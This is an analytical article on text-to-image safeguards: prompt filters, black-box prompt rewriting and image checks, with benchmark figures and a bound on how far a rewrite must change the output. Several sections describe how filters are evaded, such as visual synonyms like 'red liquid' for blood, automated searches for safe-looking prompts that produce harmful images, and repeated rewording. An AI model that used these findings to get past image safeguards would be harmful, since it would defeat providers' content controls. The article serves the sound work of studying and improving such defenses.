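# Prompt filters and black-box prompt rewriting for text-to-image models: why filters fail, and how rewriting is tested on nudity, copyrighted characters and artistic styles

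## How image generators and their safeguards are arranged

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Examples include OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and its successor ChatGPT Images, the Stable Diffusion models, which anyone can download, and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models. The companies that offer such models forbid some pictures, and they often try to enforce the ban by acting on the prompt alone. A prompt filter reads the prompt and either lets it through or blocks it. Prompt rewriting replaces the prompt with one meant to be safer before it reaches the model, which is itself unchanged. Both methods need little computing power because they act before the heavier work of generating an image begins. How much they protect depends on how tightly the wording of a prompt controls the picture.

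### From a prompt to an image

Most research on the subject uses diffusion models, which have two main parts. The text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, lists of numbers that represent its meaning. The generator starts from random noise and, guided by these vectors, removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps. A number called the random seed determines the starting noise, so changing the seed changes the image even if the prompt stays the same. Repeating a run with the same model, settings, prompt and seed reproduces the image.

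Some newer image generators are autoregressive rather than diffusion models. They produce an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model produces text. As in diffusion models, the result depends partly on chance, which here affects the choice of each piece. OpenAI (2025) said in an addendum to its GPT-4o system card (a developer's public report on a model's risks and safeguards) that the image generator built into ChatGPT was autoregressive, whereas DALL·E was a diffusion model.

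A prompt therefore stands for a whole distribution of possible images, and each request draws one of them. Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026), in *SPOT*, write this distribution as $G(\cdot \mid c)$, where $c$ is the prompt. If a detector gives every image $x$ an unsafety score $U(x)$ between 0 and 1, the risk of the prompt is the average score over its images:

$$u(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G(\cdot \mid c)}[U(x)]$$

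With a yes-or-no detector, a prompt with a risk of 0.05 produces one bad image in twenty on average. A prompt's risk is therefore the rate at which it produces bad images, rather than a safe-or-unsafe label like the one a single image gets.

OpenAI ran into this while building an image classifier for DALL·E 3. As OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) recounts, the developers first labeled their training images by the prompt: if a text moderation tool flagged the prompt, they counted the image as unsafe. But flagged prompts could still give safe images, and the wrong labels made the classifier worse. When the developers relabeled the images with a tool that looked at the pictures, the classifier's accuracy score rose from 73.9 to 81.1 on the test set where it had been weakest. (The score is the area under the curve, on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.)

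Because the same prompt can produce different images, a test must also define what it counts. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines two rates for a test of 4,703 prompts with ten images each: the share of all images that are unsafe, and the share of prompts that yield at least one unsafe image. If every prompt had a 5% chance of an unsafe image on each draw, the first rate would be 5% and the second about 40%, because $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. The second rate better reflects the situation of a user who can retry a prompt.

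In two studies, though, changing the seed had little effect on average results. *VisualPrompter* (2025) ran two models with five seeds each on a benchmark of over a thousand prompts, and the average scores hardly changed. It concluded that seeds affect an image's layout more than its content. *No Safe Dose* (2026) measured a model's unsafe rate over 10,000 images at a time and found it very stable across generation seeds. Both results are consistent with a prompt producing a distribution of images, since averages over thousands of images can be stable even when single images vary. That stability is useful for measuring a model but is little help to a filter that has to judge one request. *VisualPrompter* was also concerned with whether an image contains what the prompt describes, and things the prompt leaves open, such as what a person is wearing, may well vary more.

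### Where a safeguard can act

Safeguards can act on the prompt, inside the model, or on the finished image. *SafeGuider* (2025) separates internal defenses from text filters and image filters, while Lee and colleagues divide the internal defenses further into methods that alter the denoising steps and methods that edit the generator itself.

A prompt filter may be a blocklist (a list of words or names that trigger a refusal), a trained classifier, or a language model applying a written policy. Rewriting is another safeguard that acts on the prompt.

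A developer can build safeguards into the image generator itself by removing unwanted images from the training data, editing the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) so that it loses a concept, or steering the denoising away from certain results. Lee and colleagues object that editing the generator changes it for everyone, so harmless prompts may also produce different pictures, and that each change of policy may require new training.

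The last safeguard is an image check, in which a classifier or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) inspects the image before the user sees it. Its great advantage is that it judges the generated image rather than a prediction of it. But the provider has already used the computing power to generate the image, and if the image fails the check, the user usually gets nothing.

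DALL·E 3, which OpenAI released in October 2023, is a useful historical example because its system card lists the safeguards one by one:

| Safeguard | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refusals | Conversation | ChatGPT declines to write an image prompt on some sensitive subjects |
| Prompt input classifiers | Messages between user and ChatGPT | Classifiers flag messages that may break the usage policy, which leads to a refusal |
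| Blocklists | Text | Lists of terms in several categories, which OpenAI compiled from its work on DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and early users' results |
| Prompt transformations | Text | ChatGPT rewrites the request, for instance taking out the names of public figures and making branded objects generic |
| Image output classifiers | Finished image | Classifiers inspect the picture and may block it |

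Four of the five safeguards act on text. OpenAI added them to measures inside the model. It had filtered the most explicit sexual and violent images out of the training data, though less broadly than for DALL·E 2, partly because the broad filters had disproportionately removed pictures of women. It also used what it called classifier guidance. When the image classifier detected a racy picture, the system resubmitted the prompt with a flag that steered the generator away from images that would trigger the classifier.

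One of OpenAI's tests gives an idea of how much each layer blocked. The company took 500 prompts from its early trial that were likely to produce images of public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component, which included the output classifier, refused another 29.0%. About 0.7%, or three or four prompts, produced a picture of a public figure. The remaining third or so produced images without one.

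OpenAI removed DALL·E 3 from its API in 2026. It retired the DALL·E assistant in ChatGPT that August, according to Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images*. OpenAI's newer image generator still has layered safeguards. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes a language model that checks the request against policy before generation and a second model that checks all input text and images, as well as the generated picture. In a test with prompts written to break the rules, between 1 and 1.5% still produced an unsafe image that the system would have shown. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists the release of version 2.6 on November 4.

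The best published comparison of the prompt layer with the image layer comes from the version before those two. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and an automated grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. OpenAI calculated that the image layer alone would have stopped 87.3% of those 685 and the prompt layer alone 77.2%. Together they would have stopped 96.1%, leaving 27 images. The prompt layer was weaker but not redundant, since it would have stopped 60 images that the image layer missed.

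In the product's "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, the prompt layer did much worse, catching 47.8% of 464 violating images, against 76.9% for the image layer. OpenAI trained this mode to turn adversarial requests into safe ones, so it produced far fewer violating images. The remaining ones probably came from requests whose wording was less obviously harmful. All these figures count only violating images, so a filter that blocked every prompt would score 100%. They don't measure over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

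### Who can reach which part

Which of these safeguards someone can use or study depends on their access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, a person can design inputs, submit them and analyze the outputs. For an image model, they can send prompts and see the resulting images, but can't read or change the weights, the text encoder or the sampling process (the steps that turn noise into a picture).

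Partial access, which Casper and colleagues call grey-box, exposes some of the system's inner workings. Someone who can run the text encoder can compare the vectors of two prompts, or alter the vectors before they reach the generator. Someone who can set a negative prompt can name what the picture should not contain, and the sampling process moves away from that text at each step. This works only where the provider has opened up that part of the process, even though it looks like ordinary prompting. Full, or white-box, access includes the weights and the freedom to retrain the model. Casper and colleagues add a category called "outside-the-box" access for knowledge about the system, such as its documentation and training data.

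Commercial products sit at different points on this scale. OpenAI's developer reference page, *Images*, lists what a customer could set for GPT Image 2 in the spring of 2026: the prompt, the number of images, their size, quality and file format, and one of two levels of moderation. The list includes no seed, negative prompt or access to the text encoder. The interface returned a revised prompt only for DALL·E 3, so GPT Image 2 customers did not receive one. Magnific's *Black Forest Labs FLUX.2 [flex]* describes another firm's model that Magnific offers to its customers. They can also set the seed, the number of steps and the guidance scale, which governs how strongly the prompt steers the image. These settings give customers limited grey-box access, but no access to the weights.

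Two groups usually have only black-box access. One is companies that build products on another firm's model, as Adobe does with GPT Image 2. In *Do your third-party models such as GPT Image 2 have stricter content...*, a post on Adobe's forum, the customer txiawd (2026) complained of being unable to get images through Adobe that OpenAI's own site produced. Such a company can add its own checks before and after the model but cannot change what happens in between. It also learns little from a refusal. According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, the error message may include the stage of the block (input or output) and a coarse category such as "sexual" or "violence", but not the classifiers' scores.

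Outside auditors are the other group. Casper and colleagues found in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, voluntary external audits of leading AI systems had mostly relied on black-box access. They point out that an auditor with only this access cannot study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system. If no forbidden image appears, the auditor cannot tell whether the model would never have made one or a filter caught it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also describes black-box access as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but recommends it as the minimum an auditor should have because the results reflect how the system behaves in use. The two positions are compatible, since black-box testing is a sound way to measure a product as a whole but a poor way to find out which part prevented a forbidden image.

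People in either group can work with the prompt and the image. They can block or change the prompt, generate another image, or discard the result. Black-box rewriters combine these steps, and most of the research on them uses open models that the researchers choose not to modify. Lee and colleagues, for instance, tested their method on three diffusion models without altering any of them. Such results should be applied to closed commercial services with some care, because a closed service has its own filters before and after the model and may rewrite the prompt again.

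### Three kinds of forbidden content

Nudity, copyrighted characters and artistic styles pose different problems for a safeguard, and a method that handles one may fail on the others.

Nudity is visible in an image. People disagree about which images to prohibit (OpenAI's early testers of DALL·E 3 found nudity in medical scenes, for example), but once a provider has set a rule, a classifier can apply it using only the image.

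Whether an image shows a copyrighted character depends on how closely it resembles a particular work. A cartoon mouse is acceptable unless it looks like somebody's existing mouse, so the judge, human or machine, has to know the original. The prompt need not name the character. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it transformed or refused some requests that might infringe copyrights or trademarks, but could not anticipate every permutation. It also wrote that even common objects may come out branded when the model strongly associates them with a brand.

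A style is even harder to define, because it runs through many works and a picture can share it without reproducing any of them. Copyright generally protects particular works, so a picture in an artist's style that copies none of the artist's pictures may not infringe. OpenAI's card discusses styles separately from copyright and cites concerns in the creative community, not legal claims. OpenAI responded by refusing requests for the style of a living artist and keeping a blocklist of living artists' names, but both measures depend on the artist's name. The card shows two pictures of a cat, one from a prompt that mentions Picasso and one from the same description without his name. Deciding whether the second is free of his style would require a definition of imitation.

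## Why a prompt's wording does not settle what the image shows

A prompt filter runs before the image is generated, so it has to predict from the wording whether the image would break the rules. It can block prompts that would produce acceptable images and allow prompts that would produce prohibited ones. Some of these errors would remain even if the filter interpreted every prompt correctly.

### Kinds of prompt filter

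Blocklists are the simplest prompt filters. They are fast, and it is easy to see why a prompt was blocked. But they ignore context. A blocklist that contains the word "nude" stops a request for nude-colored shoes but lets through a prohibited request that uses none of the listed words.

Developers train a classifier, often a small language model, on prompts labeled safe or unsafe. The classifier gives each new prompt a score, and the provider blocks every prompt that scores above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more unsafe prompts but also blocks more harmless ones.

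The third kind is a language model that applies a written policy. The provider can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model, and the model can take context into account. It is also the slowest kind. Jin, Weng and colleagues timed several filters in *JailbreakDiffBench*, a 2025 conference paper. A word matcher took about 1 millisecond per prompt, small classifiers took 17 to 31 milliseconds, and Llama Guard 3, a language model that Meta built for moderation, took 1,373 milliseconds.

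### Many texts for one picture, many pictures for one text

No prompt filter is fully reliable, because filters check text, while most of the rules forbid certain pictures. Differently worded prompts can produce the same picture, and a single prompt can produce a range of pictures. The wording therefore won't always match what the image shows, and a filter will get some of these mismatches wrong however accurately it classifies text.

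A provider may want to refuse some requests because of their wording alone, whatever image they would produce. But a rule against showing nudity or a protected character applies to the image the user sees.

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested how text filters handle prompts whose wording changes but whose content does not. They had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts, about half of them harmful, in five varieties of English, and ran three filters on the results. On the standard English originals, a small open-source classifier caught 71.6% of the harmful prompts and wrongly blocked 15.6% of the harmless ones. In Chicano English, it blocked 43.8% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed most of the harmful prompts, catching 30.0% of the originals and 4.6 percentage points fewer in Jamaican English.

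Dialect hardly changed how unsafe the images were. When Kim and colleagues gave the prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model, without any safeguard, the images' average unsafety scores moved by less than two points in every dialect, on scales that run to 100 or more. Unfamiliar spelling did not explain the classifier's false positives on dialect prompts either. The researchers added enough typing errors to the original prompts to shift them as far as the dialect did, as measured by a text encoder, and the false positives stayed almost the same. The dialect prompts were machine-generated and no native speakers checked them, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

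Conversely, the same prompt can produce different images when run repeatedly. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,184 prompts meant to draw out unsafe content and made ten images from each prompt. They also translated some longer prompts into Chinese. On the translated prompts, a 2024 model called Janus produced one or two unsafe images in ten for the typical prompt and six in ten for the worst. At least a quarter of these prompts produced none.

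The image also depends on which model generates it. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba, tested five current models on 10,000 prompts, most of them descriptions of real images written by a vision-language model. The same pornographic prompts produced pornographic images 30.5% of the time on one model and 76.9% on another. Fine-tuning can also change what a model generates, so a filter that suited the original model may not suit the fine-tuned version. *SPQR* (2025) describes models that produced safe images until someone fine-tuned them on harmless pictures, after which they generated explicit ones.

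The risk $u(c)$, the average unsafety of a prompt's images, makes it possible to say how much error is unavoidable. Suppose that a filter knew this number exactly for every prompt, and that each image is either safe or unsafe. The filter still has to treat all of a prompt's images alike. If it passes the prompt, a share $u(c)$ of the images is unsafe. If it blocks the prompt, it withholds a share $1-u(c)$ that would have been fine. When both errors count equally, the best it can do is choose the smaller one each time, and its average error is

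$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\left[\min\bigl(u(c),\,1-u(c)\bigr)\right]$$

A filter that checks only the prompt can avoid all errors only if every prompt gives unsafe images either always or never. If a prompt gives an unsafe image 5% of the time, blocking it prevents nineteen safe images for every unsafe one. An image check avoids this limit because it checks each image separately, though it makes other mistakes.

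### Errors in both directions

Harmless words can describe prohibited content. When testers tried to generate forbidden images with early versions of DALL·E 3 in 2023, OpenAI found that such words often worked, and called them visual synonyms. Its published example is "red liquid" for "blood". The two phrases can produce the same image but don't mean the same thing, so a filter that compares meanings is unlikely to treat them alike. Adding "red liquid" to a blocklist would stop this one case, but it would also block harmless requests that use the phrase for wine, paint or cough syrup. OpenAI concluded that visual synonyms expose a weakness of input classifiers and that a system needs several layers of protection.

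Visual synonyms are still a problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AEGIS* that listing them all at the input is impractical because people can keep inventing new ones. They also examined why text-based defenses miss them. In a Stable Diffusion model, the unfinished image behaves like that of a harmless prompt during the early denoising steps and moves toward the prohibited content only later, well after a prompt filter has checked the text.

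Better image models may make this harder. Leng and colleagues compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5, from 2024, with five models that combine a language model and an image generator. On long, descriptive prompts, the Stable Diffusion models produced unsafe images 20% and 28% of the time, and the other five between 30% and 61%. The Stable Diffusion rates were lower partly because those models often failed to interpret the prompts. Given 50 slang-heavy prompts, they produced garbled pictures 66% and 80% of the time, and about as often when the researchers replaced the unsafe words with harmless ones. An indirect phrase that failed on an old model may therefore work on its successor, so a filter has to keep up with the image model's ability to interpret language.

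In other cases, the user gets an unsafe picture without wanting one. OpenAI distinguished these cases from visual synonyms, where the user wants the prohibited content. An early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced suggestive images from innocent prompts, such as descriptions of a picnic in a park or a woman's shocked face. The problem was most noticeable in pictures of women. By launch, the rate had fallen to 0.7% on a set of prompts chosen to provoke such images. The fix acted on the image, by steering the generator away from racy results, because the prompts contained nothing for a filter to catch.

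*ART*, a 2024 conference paper by Li, Chen and colleagues, describes an automatic search for prompts that read as safe but produce harmful images. The system wrote prompts aimed at seven kinds of harmful content, and a prompt counted as safe only if four text classifiers all passed it. The researchers made five images from each safe prompt and counted the prompt as a success if any of six image detectors flagged at least one image. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model from 2022, 56% of all the prompts the system wrote succeeded. Among the prompts that passed the text classifiers, the rate was 61% for sexual content and 78% for violence. Two other Stable Diffusion models had overall rates of 58% and 63%.

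These figures don't measure how often an ordinary user gets an unsafe picture. The search targeted harmful content, so many of its prompts are probably closer to visual synonyms than to innocent requests. The rate is also higher because a prompt counts if any of six detectors flags any of its five images. The same paper has a more useful comparison group, in which 16 of the 248 ordinary photo captions that passed the text classifiers (6.5%) led to at least one flagged image. The detectors raised 24 flags on 1,240 images, so they flagged fewer than 2% of them, and Li and colleagues attribute these flags mainly to the detectors' sensitivity. Wang and colleagues tested current models and found that no group of harmless prompts produced risky images more than 3.2% of the time, although they had written some of the prompts to come close to the forbidden categories.

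The reverse error occurs when a suspicious prompt produces an acceptable picture. OpenAI encountered it when using prompt labels to train its image classifier, and it is also common in the prompt sets that researchers use for testing. The widely used I2P set contains 4,703 prompts written by real users, each labeled with the kind of inappropriate content it might produce. When Jin and colleagues had people relabel these prompts, they judged 36.3% to be safe or irrelevant. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, generated images from the I2P prompts and found that 32% were risky. The prompts that Wang and colleagues labeled risky produced risky images between 21.6% and 94% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of content. Blocking a suspicious prompt that would produce an acceptable picture may still be right if the policy forbids the request itself, but if the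 policy concerns only the picture, the user loses an image that would have been allowed.

### When unsafe prompts are rare

The number of errors a filter makes depends on how many unsafe and harmless prompts it receives. Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are unsafe. Its filter catches 95% of the unsafe prompts (its recall) and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones (its false positive rate). The filter therefore blocks 4,750 unsafe prompts and misses 250, but it also blocks 19,900 of the 995,000 harmless prompts. Only about 19% of the 24,650 blocked prompts are unsafe.

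In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts is unsafe, the recall is $r$ and the false positive rate is $f$, the share of blocked prompts that are really unsafe is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

With $\pi$ this small, the false positive rate matters far more than the recall. Perfect recall would raise the share from 19% to 20%, while halving the false positives would raise it to 32%.

The same arithmetic applies to unsafe images that nobody requested. In the example, 975,100 harmless prompts pass the filter. If one in a thousand of them produces an unsafe image, that makes about 975 unsafe images. The 250 unsafe prompts that the filter missed can produce at most 250, at one image each. If a service has a good filter and few malicious users, most of its unsafe images could therefore come from harmless prompts, and improving the filter would not prevent those.

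### How filters score on fixed tests

Two benchmarks from 2025 report results by type of content. For one of them, Zhang and colleagues assembled 6,432 risky prompts in 14 categories, taking some from earlier collections and having GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, write others. GPT-4o also polished the wording of every prompt to make the risky meaning clear. People then checked the categories and removed prompts that failed to produce the intended content on two image models.

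The researchers attached the filters to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and made two images per prompt. A prompt counted against the filter if at least one risky image got through. A vision-language model judged the images after being told which risky elements to look for. The two text filters were a keyword list and a trained open-source classifier, which Kim and colleagues later tested on dialects. The two image filters were a detector of sexual content and Q16, a general classifier for inappropriate images. The table gives the percentage of prompts that still produced a risky image.

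| Content | No filter | Keyword list | Text classifier | Sexual-content image detector | Q16 image classifier | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 98 | 2 | 1 | 17 | 83 | 0 |
| Borderline pornography | 92 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 84 | 0 |
| Bloody content | 68 | 12 | 26 | 67 | 18 | 11 |
| Cartoon characters | 83 | 3 | 59 | 82 | 79 | 3 |
| Logos | 74 | 2 | 63 | 74 | 72 | 2 |
| Political figures | 91 | 18 | 31 | 91 | 76 | 18 |
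| Mean of all 14 categories | 79 | 12 | 25 | 66 | 51 | 9 |

(The mean for the text classifier comes from its 14 category results. The paper prints 17%, which does not match them.)

The text filters did much better than the image filters, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that risks are generally easier to identify in a prompt than in an image. But the test favors text filters, so this is weaker evidence against this section's argument than it seems. The researchers had polished the prompts to make the risk explicit, and they found existing keyword lists too narrow and compiled their own for the benchmark. Neither image filter was designed to recognize copyrighted material, so their poor results on cartoon characters and logos are unsurprising. The benchmark also contains no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure how often the filters wrongly block them.

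Jin and colleagues did include 10,000 harmless prompts, taken from a collection of real users' requests, along with 3,750 prompts that people had confirmed as requests for prohibited content and 2,000 adversarial prompts that earlier researchers had designed to evade filters. The last column below applies each filter's results to the imaginary service with 0.5% unsafe prompts.

| Filter | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless prompts blocked | Sexual content caught | Copyright cases caught | Share of blocked prompts that are unsafe, if 0.5% of all are |
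|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matcher | 15.6% | 1.6% | 30.5% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| Open-source text classifier | 83.5% | 14.6% | 86.9% | 45.0% | 2.8% |
| OpenAI moderation service | 43.8% | 0.1% | 69.7% | 5.1% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 13.8% | 89.8% | 56.2% | 3.0% |
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 54.8% | 92.5% | 88.2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o with examples | 86.7% | 28.7% | 86.2% | 67.1% | 1.5% |

The word matcher caught less than a sixth of the unsafe prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues' keyword list stopped most of theirs. A blocklist's success depends on how well its words match the prompts it receives. GPT-4o caught the most unsafe prompts but also blocked more than half of the harmless ones. Adding a few worked examples to its instructions cut that rate nearly in half, so the rate depends on the instructions as well as the model.

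All the filters except GPT-4o performed much worse on copyright cases than on sexual content. Sexual requests tend to use a limited vocabulary, while catching a copyright case may require recognizing one character among thousands, possibly from a description alone. Neither benchmark has a separate category for artistic styles.

Jin and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check finished images, where it caught 86.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the harmless ones. When it had only the prompts, it wrongly blocked 54.8% of the harmless ones. The test sets and instructions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that an image gives a checker more information than a prompt does. Checking images doesn't guarantee better results, though, since OpenAI's moderation service caught only 4% of the unsafe images in the same test.

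### Evasion as adaptation

When a filter refuses a prompt, the user learns that the wording failed and is likely to try another. The prompts a filter receives in use therefore depend on what it has already blocked, and the ones that get through are those it classifies worst. The prompts in a fixed test set don't change in response to the filter, so few of them are of this kind unless somebody wrote them with that filter in mind. Accuracy measured on the test set will usually be higher than the filter's accuracy in a service with determined users.

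Repeatedly rewording a prompt can get it past a filter even if the user learns nothing from each refusal. If the filter catches 95% of rewordings and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 14 times has about an even chance of getting at least one through, since $1 - 0.95^{14} \approx 0.51$. Real attempts aren't independent. A user who notices which changes help will need fewer tries, and one who keeps making the same mistake will need more. Many people who reword a prompt have done nothing wrong. In the imaginary service, 19,900 of the 24,650 refusals go to harmless requests, and trying different words is the sensible response. These users therefore behave much like those who are trying to evade the filter.

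In benchmark tests, Zhang and colleagues found that filters that did well on the original prompts let through many more risky images after automated methods rewrote those prompts. They also found that different types of filter had different weaknesses.

Adding known evasions to a test set is of limited help because they go out of date. In tests by Jin and colleagues, one small classifier caught 98% of an older set of adversarial prompts but only 23% of ordinary requests concerning illegal activities, so a good score against old evasions is weak evidence that a filter will stop other harmful prompts. The image models have changed too. The makers of those adversarial prompts had tuned them on early Stable Diffusion models. When Wang and colleagues ran the same family of prompts on five current models, it produced pornographic images between 1.2% and 25.5% of the time.

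A prompt can also get past a filter without producing a forbidden image. The bypass rate is the share of test prompts that get past a filter, whatever image they produce. The attack success rate is the share that produce an image judged to break the policy. The attack success rate can be much lower, because rewording a prompt to look harmless may also remove what made it harmful.

Jin and colleagues measured how often disguised prompts got past the filters and how often they produced harmful images, using seven image models, 400 prohibited requests and five published ways of disguising them. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts and a trained classifier checked the images, and a bypass meant getting past both. Two of the methods had bypass rates of 50% to 59%, but only 2% to 8% of the prompts ended in a harmful image. For the other three methods the two rates were the same, between 0.5% and about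 8%. The best of these three produced harmful images about as often as the first two, although the bypass rate alone would make the first two look several times more dangerous. The researchers left out copyright because the results were too hard for people to verify, so the test doesn't show how well the methods work on copyrighted characters.

Attack success rates are measured per attempt, so a low rate does not rule out eventual success. A user who fails 95% of the time can keep trying, and the provider has to stop every attempt to prevent the image.

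### Can a language model close the gap?

Defenders of prompt filters can reply that most of these filters interpret prompts poorly. A language model that reasons about what the user wants could recognize euphemisms, disregard dialect, and distinguish requests for medical illustrations from requests for pornography.

Much of this is right, and classifiers that interpret prompts better do avoid several of the errors above. When Kim and colleagues trained a small classifier on standard English alone, its false positive rate in the dialects differed from that in standard English by an average of 11.5 percentage points. The gap disappeared when they trained it on equal amounts of data from all six varieties. Wang and colleagues found that two ordinary prompt classifiers raised false alarms on 8% and 13% of harmless prompts, compared with 4% to 7% for classifiers that used the image models' own,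 larger text encoders. GPT-4o found 88% of the copyright cases, almost twice as many as the best small classifier. It dates from 2024, and later models interpret text considerably better, so its false positives are not a good reason to reject the whole approach.

But interpreting a prompt better helps only when the text contains the information the filter needs. The person who asked for a picnic had no bad intention to detect. Two people can send the same request for red liquid, one wanting paint and the other blood, and if nothing else in the conversation distinguishes them, a filter can't tell which is which. A filter also can't predict which of a prompt's possible images the model will randomly generate.

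A provider could train the filter on earlier prompts and the images its own model produced from them. Such a filter would estimate the risk of a prompt rather than the user's intent, and it might catch many visual synonyms. It would need retraining for each new image model. Even if it learned $u(c)$ exactly, the error in the formula above would remain.

OpenAI's results with ChatGPT Images 2.0 fit this account. The prompt layer did much worse in the thinking mode, where reasoning had already dealt with most of the plain requests.

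### Why providers keep prompt filters

Prompt filters are still useful, partly because they need little computing. The five models that Wang and colleagues tested took 5 to 28 seconds to generate one image on a data-center chip. A small text classifier needs a few hundredths of a second, so a provider can check every prompt and save the computing for each image it refuses to generate. Blocking a prompt also keeps the forbidden image from being created, so nobody can leak it or show it by mistake.

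Filters also stop plain requests, and many people who want a forbidden picture will presumably ask for it plainly. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, a keyword list alone cut the share of explicit prompts that produced a pornographic image from 98% to 2%. The test conditions favored the filter, but conditions also favor it when a user doesn't try to disguise a request.

A prompt filter also catches some of what an image check misses, as it did in OpenAI's tests. Wang and colleagues tried the same combination on open models, with a text classifier before the model and an image classifier after it. In their test, 44% to 57% of requests ended safely without safeguards, and 97% to 99% did with both checks. They had trained the classifiers on the same kind of data as the test, which helps accuracy. The two checks refused 9% to 11% of the harmless requests that would have given a safe picture.

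## Safety against fidelity: what a rewrite must give up

Prompt rewriting can give a user who asked for a forbidden picture a permitted one instead of a refusal. The quality of the substitute depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the request apart from the prohibited content. Researchers judge fidelity by several standards, and the same rewrite can do well on one and badly on another.

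### What counts as faithful

Suppose a service forbids nudity, and a user asks for a somber oil painting of a nude woman reading by a window at dusk. The rewriter puts her in a blue dress and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. The request had seven elements: the somber mood, the oil paint, the woman, her nudity, the reading, the window and the dusk. The new picture keeps all six of the permitted elements, so its fidelity is six out of seven when judged against the original prompt and perfect when judged against only the permitted part.

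Another standard is that a safeguard should not change behavior on harmless prompts. Whether the rewrite meets it depends on the service's policy. If the service bans all nudity, the prompt isn't harmless and this standard doesn't apply. If the service allows nudity in art, the prompt was harmless and the rewrite is a failure.

Closeness to the original prompt is the easiest standard to apply because nobody has to decide which part of a request is prohibited. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, used it to train a rewriter. For an original prompt $p_0$ and an image $x$, the reward is

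$$R(p_0, x) = \bigl(1 - q(x)\bigr) + \beta\, s(p_0, x)$$

where $q(x)$ is a classifier's score for how inappropriate the image is, $s$ measures how well the image matches the original prompt, and $\beta$ sets how much the match counts. When the request is prohibited, the two terms pull in opposite directions, since the picture that matches the prompt best is usually the forbidden one. The same standard works better where nothing is forbidden. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026), which concerns rewriting prompts to get better pictures, has an evaluator judge each image against the original prompt without ever seeing the rewrite. That is fair because the user wanted everything in the prompt.

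For prohibited requests, it makes more sense to judge a rewrite by how close it stays to the permitted part. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* turns harmful prompts into safe ones by removing the unsafe action, attribute or intent and keeping the subject, scene, style, lighting, viewpoint and composition. If the rest of the meaning changes, the researchers discard the pair. Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Safety Tax*, had people compare safe images with the original unsafe prompts and keep only those that removed the harmful elements and preserved everything else, including the style. But both groups were building training data, so they could discard hard cases that a service would still receive.

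Rewriting is hardest when the prohibited content is the main point of the request. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the meaning may then conflict with safety. In one of their examples, they disguised a prompt for xenophobic graffiti on a wall in a multicultural neighborhood in four ways and applied their method to each version. Three of the four rewrites keep the wall and the neighborhood but replace the graffiti with a bright mural that shows a diverse community or praises diversity. Someone illustrating an article about racism would get the opposite of what they needed.

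The disguises had garbled the text, which must have made it harder to rewrite faithfully. The instructions probably reduced fidelity too. They require the language model to make every scene bright, cheerful and suitable for very young children, even where this overrides the original atmosphere. The woman at the window would lose her somber mood along with her nudity, even though no policy prohibits somber images.

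A rewrite also adds details the user didn't ask for, such as a blue dress, because something has to replace what the rewriter removed. Counting the original elements that survive doesn't measure these additions.

### The least a safeguard must change

In their February 2026 paper, Lee and colleagues derive a limit on how little a safeguard can change. Let $P$ be the distribution of images that a model produces from the original prompt, and $Q$ the distribution the user gets once the safeguard has acted. With a rewriter, $Q$ is what the same model produces from the rewritten prompt. The total variation distance between the two is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of images $A$:

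$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_{A} \lvert P(A) - Q(A) \rvert$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If 30% of the old pictures and 80% of the new ones show a dress, the distance is at least 0.5.

The risk is still the average unsafety score $U$ of the images. The new risk is at least the old risk minus the distance moved:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] \ge \mathbb{E}_P[U] - \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

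With a yes-or-no detector this follows at once from the definition, taking $A$ to be the set of unsafe images. For a graded score, let $A_t$ be the set of images that score at least $t$. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the integral of the probability of $A_t$ over $t$, so

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_P[U] - \mathbb{E}_Q[U] &= \int_0^1 \bigl(P(A_t) - Q(A_t)\bigr)\,dt \\
&\le \int_0^1 \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)\,dt = \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)
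\end{aligned}$$

Suppose a prompt has a risk of 0.6 and the provider wants to lower it to 0.1. The prompt's image distribution must then move by at least 0.5. If a prompt's risk is already below 0.1, its distribution need not move.

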